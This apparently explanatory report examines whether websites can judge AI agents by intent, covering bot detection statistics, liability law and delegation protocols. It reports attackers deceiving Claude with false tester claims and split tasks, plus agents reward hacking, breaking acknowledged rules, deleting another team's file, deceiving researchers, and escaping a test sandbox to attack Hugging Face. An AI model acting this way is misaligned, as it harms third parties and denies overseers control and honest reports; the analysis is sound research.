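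In credential stuffing, a thief with a list of stolen passwords tries hundreds of accounts once or twice each, and most attempts fail because the passwords came from a different site. Someone who has forgotten a password usually tries several times to get into one account. The nearest innocent equivalent may be an office where hundreds of employees log in from one IP address on a Monday morning, but most of their logins succeed.

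DataDome's co-founder argues in TechRadar's *From crawlers to AI agents* that faking an identity is much easier than disguising intent. This is true of card testing, because a thief can copy Chrome's User-Agent string in a second but has to use a card to test it. The thief can still spread the attempts over many shops and many days, which is slower but leaves each shop with less evidence.

The argument is weaker for the co-founder's own example of an agent that makes thousands of price checks on an airline's site. That many requests may slow the site down, which could be reason enough to limit the agent, but they don't show whether the fares are for a rival airline, a travel search engine or an economist. DataDome lists scraping as a threat and defines it as "unauthorized" bulk extraction of content or prices, and software can't tell from the requests alone what the site owner has authorised.

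### An agent that reads forty prices

Suppose an AI agent opens forty product pages at an online toy shop in November, reads the prices and leaves. It may be working for a shopper with a long list of presents, a rival shop monitoring prices, a researcher measuring inflation, or a reseller planning to buy up whatever will be scarce by Christmas.

People with these four purposes might behave differently if they made the visit themselves, with the shopper lingering over pictures that the reseller would skip. An agent can remove those differences, because the same model may choose the same steps whoever asked for the prices. The forty requests would then be identical in all four cases, including their timing.

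Bayes' rule shows what the shop can learn from them. The rule gives the probability of an explanation once some evidence has come in:

P(reseller | requests) = P(requests | reseller) × P(reseller) ÷ P(requests)

The vertical bar means "given". P(reseller) is the prior probability that an agent works for a reseller, estimated before the shop has looked at what the agent does. P(requests | reseller) is the chance that a reseller's agent would send exactly these requests, and P(requests) is the overall chance that an agent would send them, across all four kinds.

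If 5% of these agents work for resellers, and each of the four kinds has the same chance, q, of sending these forty requests, then P(requests) is also q. The probability that the agent works for a reseller, given the requests, is therefore q × 0.05 ÷ q, which is the 5% the shop started with, whatever the value of q. A better detector would not help, because the requests contain nothing that distinguishes resellers' agents from the others.

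If the agents later behave differently, the shop can learn from that. The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 agents, some of which return every hour for a week.

| Whom the agent serves | Agents at the outset | Share after the forty requests | Chance of returning hourly | Agents that return | Share of those that return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | 600 | 60% | 1% | 6 | 2% |
| Rival's price monitor | 250 | 25% | 90% | 225 | 85% |
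| Researcher | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 4% |
| Reseller | 50 | 5% | 50% | 25 | 9% |

The shop can now be fairly sure that a returning agent is a price monitor. It should also raise its estimate that the agent is a hoarder from 5% to 9%, but if it blocked every returning agent as a hoarder, it would be wrong about 10 times out of 11.

Card testing is much easier to recognise, and a second way of writing the rule shows why. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. For the forty requests, the ratio is 1. If twenty failed cards in ten minutes occur in half of all card tests but in only one honest session in 200,000, the ratio is 100,000. If one session in 1,000 is a card test, that ratio turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 100 to 1, so even a shop that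 rarely sees card testing can act on the evidence.

### Ten false alarms for every attack

Most evidence is weaker than twenty failed card payments, and most visitors are honest, so even a detector that seems excellent can be wrong about most of the visitors it flags.

Take another invented shop, which receives 1,000,000 sessions a month, 1,000 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

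| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged sessions, or 9%, are malicious. If the shop blocks them all, it turns away about ten harmless visitors for every malicious one. The detector is as accurate as its maker promised, but harmless sessions are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the attacks.

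Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags much more than catching the remaining ten attacks, which would barely change it. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions instead of 1%, about half its flags would be correct.

The shop could also run the detector only at the checkout, where the attacks happen. If 100,000 sessions reach the checkout, including all 1,000 malicious ones, the original detector flags 990 attacks and 990 honest customers. Its error rates are the same as before, but half its flags are now correct because it checks fewer harmless sessions.

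A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to flagged sessions, would raise the share to about 91% if the two made their mistakes independently. But if both rely on the speed and order of an agent's actions, an unusual but honest agent will probably set off both.

The shop can tolerate many false alarms if it responds to a flag with a puzzle that takes a person a few seconds, but far fewer if it cancels the order. DataDome says that its real-time check blocks malicious requests "with zero impact on legitimate traffic", which may refer only to speed, and its documentation gives no error rates. Without the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common abuse is, a customer can't work out how many of its flags are correct.

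### Security testers and intruders

In security work, people with opposite purposes may do the same things. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Like intruders, testers look for exposed services and known flaws, often with the same free tools. The difference is that the tester has the system owner's authorisation, under an agreement that sets out which machines the test covers and when, but nothing in the tester's traffic shows that this agreement exists.

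DataDome's researchers found that half of the requests from the AI agent OpenClaw were used to scan for vulnerabilities. This figure counts scans regardless of their purpose. Some of the people behind them may have been checking their own websites, and the figure would be the same if all of them were.

A site owner knows whether it has hired a tester, but the company whose AI model does the scanning does not. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of how hard it can be to tell defence from harm. The difficulty is that a model that receives a few files has little means of checking whether they belong to the user. OpenAI responded with a pilot scheme that gives defenders early access to its most capable models, so the decision depends partly on who is making the request.

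People can lie to an agent about authorisation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which Anthropic identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored, that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. It trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the attackers deceived the model by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and saying they were testing defences. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools, which fitted the story.

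Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps. The attackers' false story worked long enough for the campaign to begin. The sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second, eventually exposed the deception. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product was misused, and the company could see only what the attackers did through Claude. It is still good evidence that a claim of authorisation proves little by itself.

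By late 2026, many attackers no longer needed to persuade an AI company of anything. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) describes what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen since September. The agency reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack. Developers originally built these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to test them. Many attackers combine them with cheap open models, which they can run without any AI company watching the requests.

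The NCSC found that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses. The frameworks are faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, but noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier one. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US federal cybersecurity agency, also reports greater speed and scale but no change in technique. It advises organisations to watch for high-volume bursts, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system sending it. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies these attacks had affected.

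Noisy traffic shows that a framework is running, but a hired tester using the same framework would be just as noisy. The defender can ask colleagues whether anybody ordered a test. If nobody did, the burst is strong evidence of an attack, but only because the defender knows something that isn't in the traffic.

Behaviour has also become a poorer guide to who is attacking. Investigators used to take technical sophistication as a sign of a well-funded group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this no longer works. People working alone used AI agents to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier.

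### Tasks split into harmless parts

The attackers in the 2025 campaign also hid their purpose by dividing the work. Their software split the operation into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, without telling any copy what the whole operation was for. Anthropic writes that each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". A copy asked to check whether a password works can't tell from that job alone whether it is helping the password's owner or someone who stole it.

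Someone can divide a task among accounts in the same way. For example, a hoarder can get round a limit of four tickets by having an agent buy four through each of ten accounts. A family of four would make the same purchase, so a seller that judges each session separately gets a likelihood ratio of about 1 each time, and multiplying the ten ratios still gives about 1. The evidence is in what the ten purchases have in common, such as a payment card, a delivery address or the second in which they began.

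AI companies face this problem when others try to copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* quotes a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. Any office worker might send that prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

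Anthropic attributed these campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It relied on matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and similar reports from other AI companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The wording of the prompts helped to show what the accounts were for, but Anthropic needed the other evidence to link them to each other.

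How an attacker organises the work may be a useful clue. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. A company can look for orchestration only if it sees enough of the operation. If an attacker gives one job to Claude, another to a rival's model and a third to an open model on a rented server, each company sees only part of it.

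### What context and history add

Defenders of intent detection can fairly reply that the toy shop doesn't have to judge the forty requests in isolation, since it also knows which products the agent looked at. A mixture of books, puzzles and bicycles looks like a list of presents, but if the agent looked at forty versions of a doll that goes on sale at midnight, it looks like it is preparing to hoard them. If the visitor has logged in, the shop also knows the account's age and purchase history.

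Lee and Elmore make a similar point by separating risk from trust. They define risk as how likely an action is to be harmful, and it may last only a moment. Trust comes from a reputation that a visitor builds over time. They imagine someone ringing a doorbell over and over late at night, which is alarming until the door camera shows a best friend from next door. A rule that blocked anyone who rang more than ten times would have kept the friend out.

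Bayes' rule can include this kind of evidence. In the earlier example, there were 600 shoppers' agents and 50 resellers' agents. If 10% of the shoppers' agents and 60% of the resellers' agents use an account less than a week old (these figures are also invented), the new accounts include 60 shoppers' agents and 30 resellers' agents. There is then one reseller's agent for every two shoppers' agents, compared with one for every twelve among all accounts. This justifies a closer look at new accounts but not blocking them, since two thirds of those blocked would be shoppers, many of them new customers.

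The shop also lacks a history of past visits where it most wants one. It knows more about people who reach the checkout, but price monitors and researchers have no reason to log in, so the shop could link their visits only by tracking everyone who reads its pages.

Linked sessions can also mislead. A teacher whose agent books forty seats for a school trip, using ten parents' accounts and one delivery address, produces almost the same pattern as the ticket hoarder. The seller could ask what the tickets are for, and a teacher could probably prove the story more easily than a hoarder could invent one. But asking takes staff time, which a seller may have for one large order but not for 10,980 flagged sessions.

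Attackers can acquire a good history, too. A thief who gets into a customer's account through credential stuffing also takes over its years of honest purchases. Even a record of paid security work may not show good intent. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws. According to Anthropic, the attacker had also broken into and extorted both companies, and treated the bounties as extra income.

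## What if an agent does harm that nobody intended?

An AI agent can do damage even when its operator is honest, its user means well and nobody has hijacked it with planted text. Site owners look for a bad purpose because most of the harmful bots they know, such as card testers and ticket hoarders, have one, and the usual classes of bot don't cover harm without one. The closest is the faulty crawler that overloads a small site. Its programmer can look for the line of code that is wrong, but there may be no such line in an agent that chooses its own steps.

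Unintended harm can happen when many individually harmless visits overload a site, when an agent makes a mistake, or when it breaks a rule or exceeds its permission to finish its task.

### Harmless visits that overload a site

Suppose a concert sells out and 6,000 fans each tell an agent to buy two seats if any come back on sale. Each agent checks the page once a minute, so the seller's server receives 100 requests a second. If it can answer only 60, the site goes down. No fan has asked for anything unusual, and one request a minute is far below any limit a site would set for a single visitor. But to the seller, this looks much like a deliberate attack, in which thousands of machines request one page until it stops answering.

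People also crash ticket sites, but they get bored of reloading a page, while an agent can keep going for weeks. Agents may also act at the same moment. If the 6,000 agents each checked once an hour, the server would receive fewer than two requests a second if the checks were spread evenly, but 600 a second if they all came in the first ten seconds of the hour.

Site owners do complain of overload. Montti (2026), in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, reports a 300% surge in automated traffic that strains servers and brings no new revenue. That figure covers automated traffic in general, not just agents with well-meaning users. Crawlers probably cause more of the load than agents do, since they make up most of the AI traffic that Thales could detect. Overload by browsing agents is foreseeable but not yet well documented.

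### Mistakes

Agents misread pages, as people do. If a shop's payment page is slow, an agent might mistake the delay for a failure and resubmit the order several times. The shop then sees a burst of payment attempts from one visitor, which at first looks like card testing. The shop could tell the difference by checking whether the card number is the same each time.

One case close to a mistake comes from a test by Gray Swan, a security startup that tests AI models, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of ready-made software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

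Gray Swan counts this as cheating. A person who did the same might plead carelessness, and a manager would want to know whether they had noticed that the file was in use. The other team has lost its file either way, and the deletion alone doesn't show whether it was done knowingly.

### Agents that cheat to finish a task

There is much more evidence of agents breaking rules. In one form of this, which AI researchers call reward hacking, an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents do this. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

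The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, set in 11 software environments, and repeated each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
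| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The scores are imprecise because the test has only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. These rates probably don't apply to everyday errands, because a test of cheating has to offer the agent some way to cheat, and many errands don't. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

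Agents sometimes break a rule they have just acknowledged. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and classed an action as cheating if it went outside that scope or if the rules explicitly prohibited it. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The institute used another language model to detect the cheating, and it can miss cases, so the true rates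 may be higher.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tests whether an operator can solve this problem by telling the agent not to cheat, using 22 models and 23 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, and is supposed to get it only by breaking into a practice system. Some agents instead looked up published solutions or read the flag from the files that ran the test. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so more than a third of their passes came from cheating.

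Kouremetis then told the models to solve the exercise legitimately and, in a third version, added a list of prohibited behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest wording, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more under instructions meant to stop them. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system itself. Clear instructions are therefore worth giving, but an operator can't rely on them.

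Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

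In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An operator that runs agents in teams may therefore see far more cheating than it would expect from testing them individually. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the agents can read their teammates' work.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can find some of these faults before release. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

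Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. These problems are worse together, because a user who doesn't learn that an agent exceeded its permission can't undo the damage. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model fell short of safety standards.

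OpenAI had no reason to want a deceptive product, and it gave up a launch to avoid releasing one. The case is good evidence that an honest developer can end up with a model that oversteps its limits. It is also evidence that developers can reduce the problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated in an offline test environment. Faisal recounts that the agents exceeded their authority by escaping and attacking the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

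Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. Any catalogue of bot abuse would list such an intrusion as an attack, but no thief or rival was behind this one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline.

The agents had a hacking task, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a shopping assistant might do. OpenAI had authorised attacks only inside the test, and the agents broke that limit by attacking systems outside it. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, calls the agents' online actions unauthorised.

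### A test for intention

If neither OpenAI nor anyone else intended the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps the agents did. Whether that makes sense depends on what "intend" means. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition that doesn't require consciousness or feelings. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, had the outcome been certain to happen anyway, the agent would have had no reason to act as it did.

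In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The test compares two numbers. An agent's expected utility, written EU below, is how good it expects the results of an action to be, by its own measure. The agent intends an outcome if some alternative action meets this condition:

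EU(chosen action) ≤ EU(alternative action, with the outcome secured)

Suppose a ticket seller allows each visitor one place in its online queue. A fan asks an agent for two seats, and the agent takes 20 places. With one place it would reach the front too late, but with 20 it gets the seats. Suppose the seats are worth 10 to the agent, and the effort of taking the extra places subtracts 1. Taking 20 places is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and taking one place is worth 0. The next table shows, for one outcome at a time, whether taking one place would have been worth at least 9 if that outcome had been guaranteed.

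| Outcome secured in advance | Value of taking one place | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The fan gets the seats | 10 | Yes |
| The agent reaches the front in time | 10 | Yes, as a means to the seats |
| Other fans wait longer | 0 | No |

The agent intended to jump the queue but not to make anyone else wait. Agents that break a rule to finish a task often intend the shortcut without taking the damage to others into account.

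The full definition deals with two complications. First, an agent may have several reasons that are enough to make it act only when combined, like someone who donates to charity partly to help people and partly for a tax deduction. Ward and colleagues therefore secure a set of outcomes at once, and they use the smallest set that makes the alternative good enough in order to exclude irrelevant side effects. Second, chance may bring about an outcome without the agent's help, so the definition allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

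Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a test of intention based on behaviour. A researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. When the user said "apple", it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

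The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the agent chooses the best action however the researcher changes the situation, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far language models meet this standard.

### Objections to the test

In one trial by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user claimed to have the knowledge, a naive reading of the test is that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, or the name may have switched it from being helpful to being cautious. A change in wording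 can alter a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the outcome the researcher meant to guarantee.

The behavioural version also covers many systems. A thermostat switches off the heating if the room is warm without it, so under this definition it would seem to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues reply that the definition fits a system better the more accurately the system can be modelled as rationally pursuing a goal. That makes intention a matter of degree, which is reasonable for research but awkward for a court that has to answer yes or no.

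Another objection is that Ward and colleagues deliberately leave indirect intent out of their definition. Lawyers use this term for side effects that are almost certain. For example, someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft doesn't want the passengers to die, but few people would accept that as an excuse. The definition therefore covers little of the harm that site owners worry about most, which is damage an agent foresees and disregards.

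A site owner also can't use the test, because the ticket seller sees each visit only once and can't replay it with the fan's seats already secured. The agent's developer could run the test in a laboratory, and might learn what a model tends to intend in similar situations.

### Risky agents without intentions

The law could avoid the question of intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. Many laws make liability depend on a state of mind, such as knowledge or purpose. If an AI program has none, a company could escape liability by having a program do what an employee would be liable for.

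Ayres and Balkin, both law professors at Yale, propose two remedies that courts already use for people and companies. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what the actor was thinking. Where a law requires proof that a person acted knowingly or purposely, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. They would keep any standard that is already stricter, such as strict liability.

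On the first approach, the queue-jumping agent would count as having intended to make other fans wait, because anyone could foresee the wait. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it did not intend this. Both accounts can be right, because Ward and colleagues try to explain why an agent acted, while Ayres and Balkin want to decide who should pay.

Only people or their organisations pay for harm that an agent causes. A company would be liable for what an agent does on its behalf, much as an employer is liable for what its staff do. It could also be liable for training or supervising an agent carelessly, or for offering others a program it should have known was dangerous.

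Whether an operator took reasonable care depends partly on how much more care would have cost. Suppose an operator's shopping agents cause other businesses $300,000 of damage a year, and a $50,000 safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would prevent three times as much damage as it costs, so leaving it out is hard to defend, even if everyone involved meant well. In the Hugging Face case, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken enough care to contain its agents, without having to decide what the agents intended.

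Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law considers a person's state of mind. People who fear punishment for innocent errors may stop saying or doing valuable things, so some laws punish only those who knew what they were doing. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear of a lawsuit. This argument is convincing for the program but less so for its users. A disabled person who depends on an agent might give it up if every error could lead to a claim.

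### Objections to objective standards

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never described what goes on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Companies can also be guilty of crimes, though they have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore reject the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they lack minds, which they call "metaphysical denial", citing Ayres and Balkin as an example. They would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and then attribute it to the people behind the agent, without making the agent a legal person.

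The two sides agree more than the phrase suggests, since Ayres and Balkin also want the law to ascribe intentions to programs. Both would hold a person or a company responsible for the harm.

That person may be hard to find. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has long dealt with nonhuman persons, such as companies and Hindu idols, through human officeholders whom it can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no such officeholder. If someone sets up an agent on a rented server and disappears, an objective standard still defines careless conduct, but there is nobody to hold to it. *Law-Following AI* (2025) instead proposes designing the agents themselves to obey human laws. The cheating studies suggest this would be hard, since some models break rules they have recognised.

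Overload is a problem for any standard that judges one party at a time. Each of the 6,000 fans behaved reasonably. If a single company ran all their agents, it could have noticed the pattern and checked the page once on everyone's behalf, so a court might call it careless for not doing so. If 60 companies ran 100 agents each, each company would have sent fewer than two requests a second, and it is hard to say which was careless.

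An objective standard also depends on what people could have foreseen, and agents find shortcuts that their makers did not expect. This objection weakens as evidence of such behavior builds up. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer can hardly say it had no idea an agent might leave its test environment. A company that picks a model known to cheat in half of its test runs, then lets it buy things unsupervised, will struggle to show that it took care.

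### What "malicious" can mean for the agent itself

Ward and colleagues' definition gives one clear sense in which an agent can intend harm. If a thief tells an agent to take down a rival's shop, and the agent would stop if the shop were already down, the agent intends the outage. But the malice is the thief's, and the agent would have pursued a harmless goal in the same way.

The evidence shows at most that agents without such an instruction sometimes break rules on purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to get a better score. If so, they meant to break in, but nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt the company. If a person broke a rule they had just acknowledged, regardless of who got hurt, we would call them reckless or dishonest before we called them malicious. Even "reckless" and "dishonest" go beyond the test results if they imply a feeling, because the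 tests record only what agents do and write.

A permanent label of "malicious" also doesn't work for an agent. It fits a card-testing bot, which does the same wrong every time it runs, but GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in about one test run in 125. Its name and operator were the same in the other runs, so a site owner would misjudge some of its visits whether they classed the model as good or bad.

The word "malicious" would fit an agent that sought to harm people without being asked to, and when the harm didn't help it finish a task. None of the tests described here found such an agent. It is still worth testing for because, according to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A developer could test for it by ensuring that the harm would happen whatever the agent did, then seeing whether the agent stopped trying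 to cause it. A site owner who encounters the agent only once can't run this test.

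## Which criteria could judge agent conduct instead?

A site owner usually deals with an agent too briefly to learn what anyone behind it intends. The owner can instead look up how the agent's operator has behaved before, check what the end user has permitted, limit what any visitor may do, and ask who will take responsibility for any damage. Researchers, security firms and payment companies have based proposals on each of these approaches.

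### Trust that grows with a record

*Bot Management Graduates*, by the market research firm Forrester, describes how what companies want to learn from bot-management software has changed. They first wanted to know whether a visitor was a bot, and later whether it was a good bot, a bad bot or a person. Forrester thinks they should now ask "How much do I trust this bot, AI agent, or human?" and choose a response to match. It has renamed the product category "bot and agent trust management", but its definition still includes analysing the intent of traffic.

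Lee and Elmore distinguish momentary risk from trust built up over time. They describe a spectrum from malicious activity to highly trusted behaviour, with a different response at each level. Cloudflare's directory of bots used to list only good ones but can now also track bots that behave badly.

A ticket seller that is wary of unknown operators could let an operator's agents buy two seats at a time once the operator has a record of undisputed orders. The seller only has to estimate how much it would lose if the next order turned out badly, without deciding whether the operator means well.

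A hoarder can still build a good record in order to misuse it. Suppose 20 honest orders unlock the right to buy 40 tickets at once. If each honest order costs $5 in fees, the record costs $100. Reselling 40 tickets at a profit of $50 each earns $2,000, after which the hoarder can abandon the name and start again. The record deters abuse only if rebuilding it costs more than the abuse earns, but raising that cost also makes things harder for honest newcomers.

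An operator's record also describes the past, while an agent's conduct depends on its current model and user and the page it is reading. For example, an operator with a good five-year record can switch to a worse model overnight.

### Proof of what the user allowed

A site could instead check an agent's delegated authority, meaning what the end user has permitted it to do, within what limits and until when. Many agents have no delegated authority to check because they act as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and, like Darinor, recommends naming both the user and the agent.

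South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work out such a scheme in detail. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one site with an account from another, or allow an app to read their calendar. It works as follows:

1. The user signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token with information about the user.
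2. The user registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, which can describe the software and its known limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and can set out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The site verifies the tokens before it lets the agent act.

The site's operator then knows that the visitor is an AI agent acting for a particular user, who has permitted the action. The delegation token can also contain a summary of the agent's goal. The site can check an order against the limits, but it has no similar way to check the goal.

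The hardest part is writing a permission that software can enforce. A fan might tell an agent to get good seats without spending too much, but a computer can't reliably test "good" or "too much". South and colleagues therefore want software to enforce structured rules, such as limits on which accounts, files or websites the agent may use. A language model could translate the user's sentence into such rules for the user to review. They concede that the model may translate badly and that people may miss the error. People who have to approve too many requests also stop reading them, which is known as prompt fatigue.

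Even a perfect translation would leave out some of the fan's preferences, because an enforceable rule such as "two seats for at most $200" still permits many purchases the fan would dislike.

Payment companies have begun to build such proofs for shopping. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a scheme in which a Visa-approved agent signs its requests using the same standard as Web Bot Auth. The merchant or its CDN checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

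The agent also sends three kinds of information: agent intent, consumer recognition and payment information. Consumer recognition shows the merchant whether the customer already has an account there. Visa defines agent intent narrowly, as an indication that a trusted agent wants to see details of a specific product or buy it, so a card tester's agent can truthfully declare that it wants to buy something.

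*Provable Authority* (2026) describes Visa's protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to develop common specifications.

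### Limits on the action itself

A proof of authority helps only if the agent presents it, and an agent in the customer's own browser may not. Loosemore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human clicked the button.

A service can control what a click does even when it can't tell who is clicking. Loosemore recommends a spending cap, a new confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. These measures apply equally to a ticket hoarder, a hijacked agent and a person who types 22 instead of 2. Ticket sellers capped purchases long before AI agents existed, and they could enforce the cap without knowing why a buyer wanted more tickets.

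A confirmation request has to reach the person by a route the agent doesn't control. If the question appears in the browser the agent is operating, the agent can click "yes". A message to the person's phone is safer, provided the agent can't also read the message.

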